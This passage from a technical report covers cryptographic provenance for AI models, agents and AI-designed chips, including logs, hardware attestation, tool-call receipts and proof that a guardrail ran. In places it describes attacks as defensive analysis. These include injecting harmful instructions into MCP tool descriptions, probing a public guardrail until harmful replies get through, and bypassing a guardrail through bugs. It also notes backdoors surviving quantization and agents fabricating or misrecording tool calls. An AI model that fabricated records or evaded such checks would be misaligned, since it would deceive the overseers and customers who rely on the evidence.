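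A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each producing valid proofs, and show one to customers and the other to regulators. Independent witnesses can guard against this by checking that each new version of the log only adds to the last one and signing the top hash they saw. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that the operator's signature on each top hash also makes misbehaviour undeniable. Anyone who obtains two conflicting signed top hashes for the same log can publish them as proof.

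The log can't prevent issuers from leaving out some of their statements. The IETF standard warns of this and advises verifiers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. A receipt is the log's signed proof that it has registered the statement.

Companies also have to keep their own copies of the records. The second version of Rekor, the public log of the open-source signing project Sigstore, no longer stores them. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to save each record and its proof next to the file it describes. If the software company loses R₂, the hash in R₃ still shows that a record existed, but nobody can recover the training settings from it.

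### When a signing key is revoked

Suppose a thief steals the company's signing key in June and the company revokes it in July. The thief can write any date into a forged record, so a verifier who has only the signatures must distrust everything signed with that key, including genuine records from March.

A dated log entry solves most of this problem. If the log registered R₂ in March, the company signed it before the theft, and the verifier can keep accepting it. The verifier rejects any record that first appeared in the log in June or later. This requires knowing when the theft happened. If the company knows only that it happened between April and June, the verifier should reject every record first logged in April or later.

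The verifier also has to trust the source of the date. The first version of Rekor took the time from its own clock and kept it outside the Merkle tree, so someone could change it without detection, according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*. With the second version, a separate timestamp authority signs the time. Sigstore recommends that the authority timestamp the signature rather than the file. A timestamp on the file could show that the file existed in March, but a thief could have signed it with a stolen key in June.

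Sigstore uses the same method to reduce the damage from stolen keys. It issues certificates that expire soon after signing, and the verifier checks that the signature's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period. Someone who steals the key a month later can't make a signature with a timestamp in that period.

The log's own key can leak too. The IETF standard allows the operator to go back to the last entry before the leak, create a new key and issue fresh receipts.

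A log's registration date is less useful when the compromised key is a chip's attestation key. The server's owner could have extracted the key long before anybody found out, so a quote that the log registered before the discovery may still be a forgery.

### What each format records and who signs it

The company could write its records in several existing formats, some of which describe a file and others a process. Two of the projects below mainly handle signing and logging.

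| Format or project | What it records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hash of every file in a released model | The publisher |
| SLSA | How a build service produced a file: the service, instructions, settings and hashes of the inputs | The build service |
| in-toto | A statement about any step and the files it concerns | Whoever carried out the step |
| Sigstore | Which person or automated job signed a file, and when | That person or job, with a short-lived key |
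| SCITT | Any signed statement, plus a receipt | The issuer signs the statement and the log signs the receipt |
| C2PA's guidance for AI | The "ingredients" of a model, such as its base model and datasets | The model's producer |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | An inventory of models, datasets and software | Often the author, but a signature is not guaranteed |

OpenSSF's format has reached two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle. It works with Sigstore or with a publisher's own keys. The basic format does not record how the publisher made the model. OpenSSF plans to add fields for the sources of the training data and the hardware.

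SLSA and in-toto come closer to the records in the chain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* lists environment variables among the things a SLSA record can contain, and these can affect a result without appearing in any script. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added requirements for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). An in-toto statement can carry a SLSA record inside it. The owner of a pipeline can also use in-toto to specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. This lets a verifier notice a missing step, such as a skipped evaluation, when the chain would otherwise look complete.

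Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is the architecture in the IETF's log standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026). A SCITT log accepts statements in any format, including the other formats in the table, and publishes its rules for admitting them.

C2PA is an industry coalition whose signed labels show how a photograph or video was made. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the labels to models, and Atlas writes its records in this format. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new dataset. Each can have its own label, which forms a chain. The producer can also attach hardware evidence and label the checkpoints saved during training, so that others can trace later versions back to a shared ancestor.

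SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the bill shows which products contain it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that even a bill that names an AI model doesn't record the process that made the product. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can change both a component and the hash listed for it. Government guidance has started to address this by adding the author's signature to the 2026 edition of the minimum elements for software bills of materials, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports.

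The CycloneDX bill-of-materials format covers machine-learning models, and version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). More than 300 tools use the format. CycloneDX scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. Entries in a bill of materials vary in reliability. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can tell what somebody stated from what the tool worked out.

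These signatures don't necessarily show how a file reached the customer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that a file uploaded to two sites has the same Sigstore signature on both. A hub could therefore distribute an old model version with a known flaw, and the signature would still verify. To catch this, the customer has to compare the version with the latest one in the publisher's log.

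For the example chain, in-toto statements suit R₁ to R₅ because they can describe any kind of step. The company could register them in a SCITT log or Rekor to timestamp them, and use OpenSSF's format for any weights it releases for download.

### Tying an evaluation to the served model

Record R₃ contains a score for *w*₁, but the customers' answers come from *w*₂. The company could also test the quantized model, but customers would still need a way to connect the new score to the answers they receive. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this. The protocol also hides the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train on them.

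1. **Prepare.** The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, which quantizes them. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions and publishes the result in a log.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the quantized weights to a fresh TEE, and the evaluator sends the test program and questions. Both encrypt their files with a key that they have checked against the TEE's evidence. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the signing. It then publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes of the weights, program and questions to the score.
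3. **Serve.** Another TEE fetches these statements from the log and loads the model. If the hash of the weights differs from the audited one, it stops. For each prompt, it returns the answer with evidence covering H(*w*₂), the prompt, the answer and the score.

In the example, the audit of *w*₂ becomes a new record, and R₅ includes its hash. A customer who receives a harmful answer can take the evidence to a regulator and show that a model with a good score produced the answer.

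The protocol also allows a developer to serve the full-precision model and point to an audit of the quantized one. Schnabl and colleagues consider this a valid approximation, but the evidence shows only that one file came from the other. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model, although other settings also differed. Someone can also build a model to behave differently after quantization. A verifier should require an audit of the exact weights being served.

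Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit on Llama-3.1-8B with three benchmarks and 500 prompts for each. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran on four processor cores without a GPU, which made it very slow:

| | Enclave | Similar machine without an enclave | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

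Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is the ratio for the machine without an enclave. Most of the expense comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with confidential GPUs. Newer benchmarks of those GPUs mostly show losses of a few percent for large models, which suggests that the overhead could be far lower.

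The prototype's hardware also weakens its security. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption, which Amazon's Nitro system does not provide, to stop physical attacks. They suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from different makers so that a verifier can choose which evidence to trust, but a weakness in any one of the TEEs could then leak the weights or the test questions.

### An unrecorded conversion

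Suppose the company quantizes the model on an ordinary computer and loads the new file onto the server without creating R₄. The customer finds *w*₂ in the deployment record but can't find a record that lists it as an output. The chain for *w*₁ is intact and its signatures are valid, but no record connects it to the model in use. The customer can't tell whether the company converted the model honestly and forgot to record it, or replaced the model.

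This break is normal for models that people download and run at home. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained model weights recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting the same file. The original weights were usually available, but no repository recorded the compiler and settings used to build the conversion program, and GGUF has no field for them.

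The missing details can sometimes be recovered. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed their other inputs and tried to reproduce eight quantized files. The published information alone wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. They then supplied two further details:

- whether the conversion program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third
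- how precisely it stores each part of the model, which the label "4-bit" does not fully determine

With both, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor, and five matched on an Arm processor. The publisher also has to supply the original file of statistics that the program computes from the sample text, and include its hash, because Liu and Tsai got a different result when they recomputed the statistics.

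A company that wants outsiders to be able to check R₄ therefore has to record how to build the conversion program on another machine, as well as the hash that identifies it. Liu and Tsai found a simpler solution for the rounding problem, a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%.

Requiring the file to match the expected one exactly is safer than accepting a close match. If the verifier allows for the differences between honest conversions, an attacker can hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights among them, and a targeted edit to the token embeddings evaded the statistical tests altogether. However, an exact match shows only that the conversion was correct, so a backdoor that was already in *w*₁ passes into *w*₂ without causing any error in the provenance record.

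### A false statement about the data

Now suppose that all the records exist, but the supplier lied in R₀ by stating that every customer had agreed to the use of their chats, when it had never asked them. The verifier does not detect the lie. The supplier's signature is valid, the log contains the statement, and *d*₀ matches the file that the company processed. The hardware evidence in the later records is also correct, because the company did train on that file.

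The IETF standard states that registering a statement proves only who made it. Evidence of whether the statement is true has to come from outside the chain, perhaps from a customer who recognises an old complaint in one of the model's answers. Someone else can then register a conflicting statement about *d*₀, and the verifier has to decide whom to believe.

Once the lie is discovered, the chain prevents the supplier from denying that it made the statement or backdating a more careful replacement. Anyone with the records can also find every affected model by looking for records that list *d*₀ as an input and following their outputs forward. In the example, this leads from *d*₀ to *d*₁, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The verifier needs its own index for this search, or a service that provides one, because the second version of Rekor has no search index.

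A false statement is harder to make when the signature comes from closer to the source. C2PA's guidance allows each photograph in a dataset to have its own label, possibly from the camera that took it. Similarly, the chat platform could sign a record of each customer's consent when the customer gives it. The verifier would then have to trust the platform instead of the supplier that sold the collection.

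### A merged model

Developers often combine two models by averaging their weights. Suppose the company takes its own *w*₁ and a model from a hub with the hash *v*, and computes each weight of the new model as

new weight = ½ × (weight in *w*₁) + ½ × (weight in *v*)

When two models are merged by averaging their weights, a weight that is 0.20 in one and 0.60 in the other becomes 0.40. The merged model has two histories, and what the verifier sees of them depends on how much the company records.

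If the company lists both inputs, the chain splits. One branch leads through R₂ to the supplier's chats. The other ends at *v*, which may have no record. The verifier knows that half of the mixture has an unknown past, which could include a backdoor or data that the company had no right to use. Merging is simple arithmetic, so a verifier with both sets of weights can repeat it and compare the hashes if the record specifies the proportions and the rounding.

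The company could instead leave out *v* and describe the merge as another round of fine-tuning on *d*₁. Without hardware evidence, the verifier would see an unbroken chain with valid signatures. Repeating the supposed training might be inconclusive, since honest training on different hardware gives slightly different weights. With genuine hardware evidence, the false record would fail because the attested training program hashes the weights it produced itself, so it would not sign a record with the merged model as its output.

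The verifier's software has to follow every branch. A program that expects one earlier record per step might trace *w*₁ back to the chats and report success without checking *v*. Atlas includes a hash of each input's record, so its format can in principle handle two parents, but Spoczynski and colleagues leave combinations of models to future work.

C2PA has not yet issued guidance on ensembles, in which several models produce an output together, and this already makes the description of adapters ambiguous. A producer may describe a base model with an adapter either as one fine-tuned model or as an ensemble of two. In the second case the base model appears twice, once on its own and once as an ingredient of the adapter. A verifier that counts models or adds up their training data has to recognise from the matching hashes that both entries refer to the same file.

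## Recording which tools, prompts and safeguards an AI agent used

A provenance chain can trace a deployed model back to its raw data, but the model is only one part of an AI agent. An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in steps and call tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. Suppose a company's agent reads an invoice in dollars, asks a currency service for the exchange rate, and pays the supplier in euros. If the payment is wrong, the hash of the model's weights does little to explain why. The cause could be the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a false line in the invoice, a new version of the payment tool or a wrong exchange rate.

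Researchers disagree about how much an agent's results depend on the software around the model, known as the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% on its first attempt in one harness and 70% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same coding benchmark. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that when three models each ran in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), switching harnesses and rerunning the same harness each changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks.

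The choice of harness may therefore matter little on average. But the reruns show that a list of components is not enough. If the same model and harness can succeed one day and fail the next, an investigator also needs a record of what happened in the failed run.

### A record for one tool call

The record for the payment could contain these fields:

| Field | Content in the example | Question it helps answer |
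|---|---|---|
| Tool identity | Name, version and hash of the payment tool's description, plus the hash of its code if available | Did the agent use the approved version? |
| Arguments | Hash of the payee, amount and currency | What did the agent ask for? |
| Reply | Hash of the bank's confirmation | What did the tool return? |
| Status and time | Success, with the start time and duration | Did the call run, and when? |
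| Context | Hashes of the model, system prompt and invoice | What did the model have to work with? |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for the exchange-rate call | Is a step missing or out of order? |

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that carries out the model's requests writes a similar record. The model cannot access the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call it made up. The signature covers the tool's name, the time, and the hashes of the arguments and reply, but not the number of results listed beside them, so somebody could change that number without invalidating the signature. The scheme uses a message authentication code, which outsiders cannot check, whereas *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes receipts with ordinary public-key signatures.

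A tool's name does little to identify it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting models to outside services. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since somebody approved it. An attacker could take over a server weeks after its approval and add harmful instructions to a tool's description, which the model reads.

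*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server sign a record of the tool's version and a hash of the software the tool depends on. The agent would then reject a tool that had reverted to an earlier version. Agents also need a standard place to find these records. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) specifies one, but today's public MCP servers do not publish attestation documents. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that even a signed tool may do harm, because the signature shows who published the exact bytes but not how the tool behaves.

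### How the hardware signs it

The chip does not have to sign every record separately. Let *c*ᵢ be the contents of record *i*, apart from the link to the previous record. The software in the TEE chains the records much as a run-time register chains measurements:

*r*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ ‖ *r*ᵢ₋₁)

After the last call, number *k*, it sets

REPORTDATA = H(*r*ₖ ‖ *a* ‖ *n*)

where *a* is the hash of the agent's final answer and *n* is the verifier's challenge. One quote then covers the whole session. An agent that runs for days can instead sign each record with a key that the hardware has attested once.

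*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines the RATS architecture with "action evidence packages", which record an action, who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The verifier gives separate verdicts on the authorisation and the machine. The most revealing case is an action that looks authorised in the agent's log but comes from a machine whose measurements don't match.

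Sokolov tested the machine verdict with a TPM. One of the TPM's registers held a measurement representing the model, and the signed quote included the hash of the outcome and a fresh challenge.

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh challenge | Attested |
| A different model measurement | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new challenge | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

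Sokolov calls this a feasibility demonstration, not a hardware guarantee. The TPM was emulated in software, the verifier was a simplified stand-in, the agent's record was artificial, and the model measurement was a made-up value rather than a hash of real weights. Sokolov also notes that if the model samples its words at random, nobody can reproduce the outcome by rerunning it. In that case, the TPM quote shows only that this outcome was tied to this machine state. The verifier also still has to trust the chip maker.

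The quote exposes an outcome that somebody swapped afterwards, but not a false one that a compromised agent recorded in the first place.

Sokolov's follow-up paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), replaced the stand-in with Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison caught the swapped outcome and an altered signature, but accepted an old quote in a new session. It repeated the session's challenge in its signed result, which made the evidence look fresh, but never compared that challenge with the one in the quote. Veraison's other TPM scheme has the same gap, according to its source code, while the schemes for AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA do compare them. Sokolov's fix worked when tested. In July 2026, a Veraison contributor proposed a change that makes the quote's challenge available for checking, but leaves out the rule that compares it with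 the session's challenge.

The follow-up also put the hash of the outcome in a TPM register, so the expected register value changed with each outcome. A verifier would need a new reference value for each action. Putting the outcome in the quote's user field, as in Sokolov's first experiment, avoids this.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that addresses the problem of a dishonest agent. Omega runs agents, the model and a supervisor in one AMD confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The agents have no network access of their own, and every tool call goes through the supervisor, which checks it against a policy, such as a limit of one purchase, and logs it. This supervision matters because, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent can acquire new tools unnoticed even inside a trusted execution environment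 (TEE).

Attesting Omega's platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but Omega can reuse most of these results. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. The prototype did not yet have the isolation meant to keep agents away from the supervisor, so the tests do not show that the isolation works. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

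### Tools outside the TEE

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) places external services outside the boundary that attestation protects. Suppose the currency service in the payment example replies that a dollar is worth 0.92 euros. The agent's evidence can show that it asked for the rate, received 0.92 and used that number. If the service has no attestation of its own, the evidence cannot show how the service arrived at 0.92 or whether it gave other customers a different rate.

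That reply is still useful because, if the rate was wrong, the record shows that the error came from the service, not the agent's arithmetic. But the verifier has to trust that the agent's software recorded the reply correctly, because an ordinary encrypted web connection leaves no signature on the content that others could check later.

The service could sign the reply itself. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello:

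1. The agent calls the service with an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and reply, the status and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner finds the receipt by the hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

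The company that runs the agent never holds the service's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach the log.

The alternative is to run the tool inside a TEE, which gives a different kind of evidence:

| | The provider signs the reply | The tool runs in a TEE |
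|---|---|---|
| What it shows | This provider confirmed this reply to this request | This code produced the reply from these inputs |
| Whom the verifier trusts | The provider | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine and the tool's code |
| What it leaves open | How the provider produced the reply | Whether data from elsewhere was true |
| Where it fits best | Payments, live prices and private databases | Calculators, code interpreters and file converters |

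A payment only counts once it is in the bank's own ledger, so moving it into a customer's TEE would not help, and a signature is better evidence. For a code interpreter, a TEE is better because the customer wants to know that the code ran as written. Forough and colleagues warn that even an attested tool can return misleading content. For instance, a currency converter in a TEE would calculate correctly but return the wrong amount if it used a false exchange rate.

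Provider receipts can also be missing. An agent that never calls a participating service gets no receipts, and a receipt log can withhold some of its entries. A receipt with no match in the agent's own records suggests that those records are incomplete. If a recorded call has no receipt, the agent may have invented the call, or the service or receipt log may just have failed. No services had adopted Sello when Figuera described it in May 2026, so designers cannot yet rely on comparing receipts with records.

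### Proof that a safeguard ran

A developer may advertise that an agent has a guardrail, a program that screens requests and replies for unsafe or false content, and then leave it switched off. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way for users to check. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves:

1. The developer starts an open-source program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The enclave measures this program.
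2. The program loads the developer's private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the developer can keep its prompts secret.
3. A relay inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a model. It passes every input, tool call and output through the guardrail.
4. The enclave signs the measurement together with a hash of the question and the response.
5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and hashes the text.

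In simulated attacks, these checks caught every change to the guardrail's code, the evidence or the response. However, the chatbot version leaves the question out of the hash, so a developer could present a genuine "no" as the answer to a different question.

The enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. An average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.05 in one test, and a fact check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16. Jin and colleagues give an average slowdown of 34%, which matches one of their two datasets, but the average across all four measurements is 30%. Producing the evidence took another 0.1 seconds. The machine cost $0.192 per hour instead of about a cent, 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

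A response can be unsafe even with proof that the guardrail ran. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail used in the tests, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The guardrail has to be public for users to check it, so a dishonest developer can test harmful replies against it until some get through. The private agent might also exploit a bug in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot run as code.

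The guardrail also depended on a remote service, because its code ran in the enclave but sent the text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a routing service. The proof therefore covers the request for a safety verdict and what the code did with the reply, but not which model gave the verdict. If a different model had answered and approved everything, the proof would still have passed. Running the safety model inside an attested TEE would let the proof cover the model too.

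### A grant proposal scored by a secret model

Bicakci's design for a funding agency shows how these records could work when the model and scoring rules have to stay secret. Bicakci describes the following process:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of approved hashes in a transparency log. The list covers the model, scoring rules, prompt template and software.
2. An applicant submits a proposal. The agency hashes the original file, removes hidden text and other content that could carry instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
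3. The TEE checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, combines it with the secret prompt and rules, hashes the result and runs the model.
4. The TEE signs a bundle containing the hashes, its own measurement, the time and the model's full output.
5. A panel of people reads the scores and makes the funding decision.

| Party | What it can verify | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant, with a copy of the bundle | The bundle refers to the submitted file, and the model and rules match the published hashes | That the rules are fair and the cleaning removed nothing important |
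| Funder | An outside provider ran the approved model and rules, and nobody changed the scores afterwards | That the model judges proposals well |
| Auditor | All of the above, and that the cleaned text really came from the submitted file | The chip maker, and whoever approved the rules |

For the last check, the auditor repeats the cleaning on the original file. An auditor with confidential access to the rules could also hash them and compare the result with the published list, without applicants needing to see the rules.

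The cleaning is the weakest step because it happens outside the TEE. The agency could drop a page and log the hash of the shortened text, and the TEE would accept the hash. The auditor would notice only by repeating the cleaning with the same program. Bicakci says a report on suspicious content becomes part of the bundle, but the formal list of signed fields doesn't include that report. Moving the cleaning into the TEE and signing the report would fix both problems.

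The bundle also does not show how many times the agency scored a proposal, so staff could run the scoring several times and file the score they prefer. Deriving the random seed from the hash of the submitted file would prevent this.

Applicants may have trouble getting the bundle because it contains notes for the human reviewers, which the agency cannot remove without invalidating the signature. Signing only the hashes of the separate parts would let the agency release the scores and withhold the notes.

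Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it. The paper describes a design and reports no tests of a working system.

### What to keep and what to hash

A full record of the payment agent's work would contain the invoice, the supplier's bank details and every page the agent read, and it would also take up space. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. At about four bytes per token, storing every exchange with the model would take 5 to 10 megabytes per task, though much of that text repeats. A Sello receipt takes 467 bytes however long the request is, so receipts for 100,000 calls a day would need only 47 megabytes.

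Hashes are enough to settle a dispute if somebody has kept the original. If the company and its supplier produce different versions of the invoice, the hash shows which one the agent read. If both have lost the original, they cannot recover it from the hash. The company should keep a full copy of anything it cannot obtain again, such as a live exchange rate, a web page or a model's randomly sampled answer. A hash is usually enough for a published software package.

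A hash does little to hide a short value that others can guess, such as a payment amount. Adding a long random number before hashing solves this, as long as the company stores that number secretly with the original text. If it later deletes both, nobody can test guesses against the hash. The funding agency could protect its rules in the same way. Otherwise, anyone with a leaked copy could confirm it was genuine by comparing its hash with the published list.

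Sello encrypts its receipts, but its public log still shows which service signed each one and which ones belong to the same access token. A competitor might therefore learn how often a company's agent uses a certain bank. A private log avoids this, but the owner then has to trust whoever runs it.

Figuera notes that the EU's AI Act sets a six-month retention period for companies that use high-risk systems. A company could keep the encrypted full text for that long and the hashes for years. But it has to choose which fields to record before the agent starts work. *Agentic process evidence* points out that a valid signature does not show that a record includes every relevant fact. If the payment agent's log left out the system prompt, its hashes cannot later show whether the instructions caused the mistake.

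## Tracing AI-assisted chip design from specification to silicon

AI agents now write circuit descriptions and run the tools that turn them into chip layouts. A chip designed this way needs a provenance chain like the one for a deployed model, with a record for each step. Attestation also depends on this chain, because the root of trust behind all hardware evidence is part of a chip.

### From specification to manufacture

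A digital chip goes through six steps:

1. **Specification.** Engineers write down what the chip must do, such as which instructions a processor must carry out and how fast.
2. **Circuit description.** Designers write code, often in the language Verilog, that defines what the chip's registers hold after each tick of the clock. Engineers call this register-transfer level code, or RTL. Registers consist of flip-flops, which store one bit each.
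3. **Verification.** Engineers check the RTL against the specification. A testbench feeds inputs to a simulated chip and examines the outputs. An assertion states a property that must always hold, and a formal tool tries to prove it or find a counterexample.
4. **Synthesis.** A program converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and flip-flops and the wires between them.
5. **Layout.** Other programs choose a position for every gate, draw the wires and add buffers so that signals arrive on time. The result is a file of geometric shapes, usually in a format called GDSII.
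6. **Manufacture.** The designers send the file to a factory, a moment known as tape-out, and the factory makes the chips from it.

Before tape-out, the layout must pass sign-off. In Silicon Sprint AUC's training guide, *Module 4*, engineers check timing and electrical behaviour first, then geometry and connections. The connection check extracts a circuit from the layout's shapes and compares it with the netlist, so it also confirms which netlist the layout came from.

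AI can take part in every step before manufacture. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reported that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Agents have come much closer since. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that produced several versions of a processor layout in 12 hours from a 219-word document. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents turned a written specification for a small RISC-V system into a layout that passed sign-off, with no human intervention after the start.

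Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main vendors of chip design tools, also sell design agents, but these agents still depend on older tools (Downing, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026). OpenAI and Synopsys are building a model to operate such tools (Uko, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, 2026). So in general, AI writes the RTL, the tests and the scripts, while conventional programs produce the netlist and the layout.

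### What each record has to hold

Every record needs the hashes of the input and output files, as in a model's provenance chain. The other fields depend on the step.

| Step | What an AI system may write or change | What else the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Requirements drawn from documents, and a plan of work | The prompt, and who approved the final text |
| Circuit description | RTL | The model's exact version, its prompt and context, and the supplier and version of each licensed circuit block |
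| Verification | Testbenches and assertions | Who wrote the tests, the tool version, and all results, including failures |
| Synthesis | Scripts and timing constraints | The tool version and settings, the library of gates and the log |
| Layout | Settings, placement and repairs | The tool version and settings, and any saved state from which the run resumed |
| Sign-off | Fixes | The version of the rules, each violation that somebody accepted, and who accepted it |
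| Manufacture | Nothing in the designs described here | The hash of the layout file that the factory received |

A product name does not identify the model, because two companies may use different weights under the same name. Cadence's customers, for example, can train its Maestro models further on their own designs (Downing, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, 2026). Several models may also work on one chip. Synopsys offers seven agents that work alongside a customer's own (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 planned and reviewed the work, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote much of the code. Each task listed the files to change, the checks to run and the acceptance criteria. That task list would make a good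 provenance record if it included hashes and a signature.

The model's context also changes. One of ChipOmni's four agents summarises the history of the work and adds lessons to a shared knowledge base. The same model with the same prompt could therefore write different RTL a month later, so the record must include a hash of the knowledge base. The designers also have to save the full history separately, because the summary leaves things out.

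Test results need particular care if AI wrote the tests. On a benchmark of 156 small circuits, Wang and colleagues found that 56% of ChipOmni's first-attempt testbenches accepted the correct circuit, and about 50% agreed with a reference testbench on deliberately faulty ones. On 83 real designs, ChipOmni's assertions caught 18.3% of planted faults, compared with 10.2% for the underlying model alone, so a chip could pass these tests with most of its faults undetected. A record that says only "all tests passed" is therefore of little use, and should also include the tests' hash and the share of planted faults they catch.

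"Passed sign-off" is ambiguous because the rules a chip design is checked against can vary. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that the geometric checks involve thousands of rules, many of which the factory and customer can negotiate.

### Why synthesis and layout hide a part's origin

Suppose an AI agent writes a block that computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*, and an engineer writes another that computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *d*. The synthesis program may build the gate for *a* AND *b* once and use it in both places. That gate has two authors, so a record that allows only one author per gate cannot describe it.

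Synthesis also discards many names. Designers organise RTL into nested blocks, but synthesis often removes the boundaries between them to make the circuit smaller or faster, a step called flattening. A wire that belonged to the processor's adder may end up with a meaningless serial number as its name. Garg and Renau (2025), in *Aligning Netlist to Source Code using SynAlign*, report that typically only 5% to 20% of wire names survive synthesis. Registers keep their names most often, partly because later checking tools rely on those names. Some design teams avoid heavy flattening so that they can still navigate the netlist, though this gives up some optimisation.

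SynAlign tries to recover the lost connections:

1. It finds wires that have the same name in the RTL and the netlist, including the chip's inputs and outputs, and treats them as fixed points.
2. For each unmatched register, it looks at which fixed points lead into it and which ones it leads to. If a register in the RTL has the same set, it matches the two.
3. It repeats this for the logic between registers, using the new matches as further fixed points.
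4. It settles for the best partial match where no exact one exists. If all of a gate's neighbours come from one line of code, it assigns the gate to that line too.

SynAlign found the right source location 50% to 93% of the time, depending on the design. For the slowest path through the Rocket processor, it was 77% accurate and took less than 20 seconds. That helps engineers find code to speed up, but a provenance record with nearly a quarter of its entries wrong would be of little use in a dispute. Rebuilding readable source code from a netlist is harder still. *Loop Rerolling for Hardware Decompilation* (Sisco, Balkind and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a new research problem.

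Equivalence checking avoids the need to trace each gate. The checker pairs the registers in the RTL with those in the netlist. For each pair, it takes the function *f* that computes the register's next value in the RTL and the function *g* that does so in the netlist, and forms

*d*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ⊕ *g*(*x*)

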